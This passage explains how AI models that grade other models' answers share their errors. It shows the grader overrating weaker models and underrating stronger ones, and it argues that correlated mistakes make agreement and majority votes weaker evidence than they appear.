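The marker gives the weaker model credit for about ten wrong answers that the two share, and marks only three of its right answers as wrong. It marks twelve of the stronger model's right answers as wrong, and so underrates that model. The true gap between the models is 30 points, but the gap in the marker's scores is less than 16.

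When Kim and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers to the HELM questions, each marker overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. They recommend checking each pair of marker and model against questions with known answers.

Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. In the example, the marker and the weaker model give the same answer to about 67 questions, and about 15% of those answers are wrong, compared with 9% if they agreed on errors only by chance. The same risk applies when a second model reviews a tutor's explanations or checks distractor labels, since it may accept the same mistaken reasoning.

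Adding models to a majority vote helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If 15 models each got 75% of questions right and made their errors independently, the vote would be right 98% of the time, but only 75% of the time if they all missed the same questions. Several weaker models that choose the same distractor can also outvote a stronger model that has the right answer.
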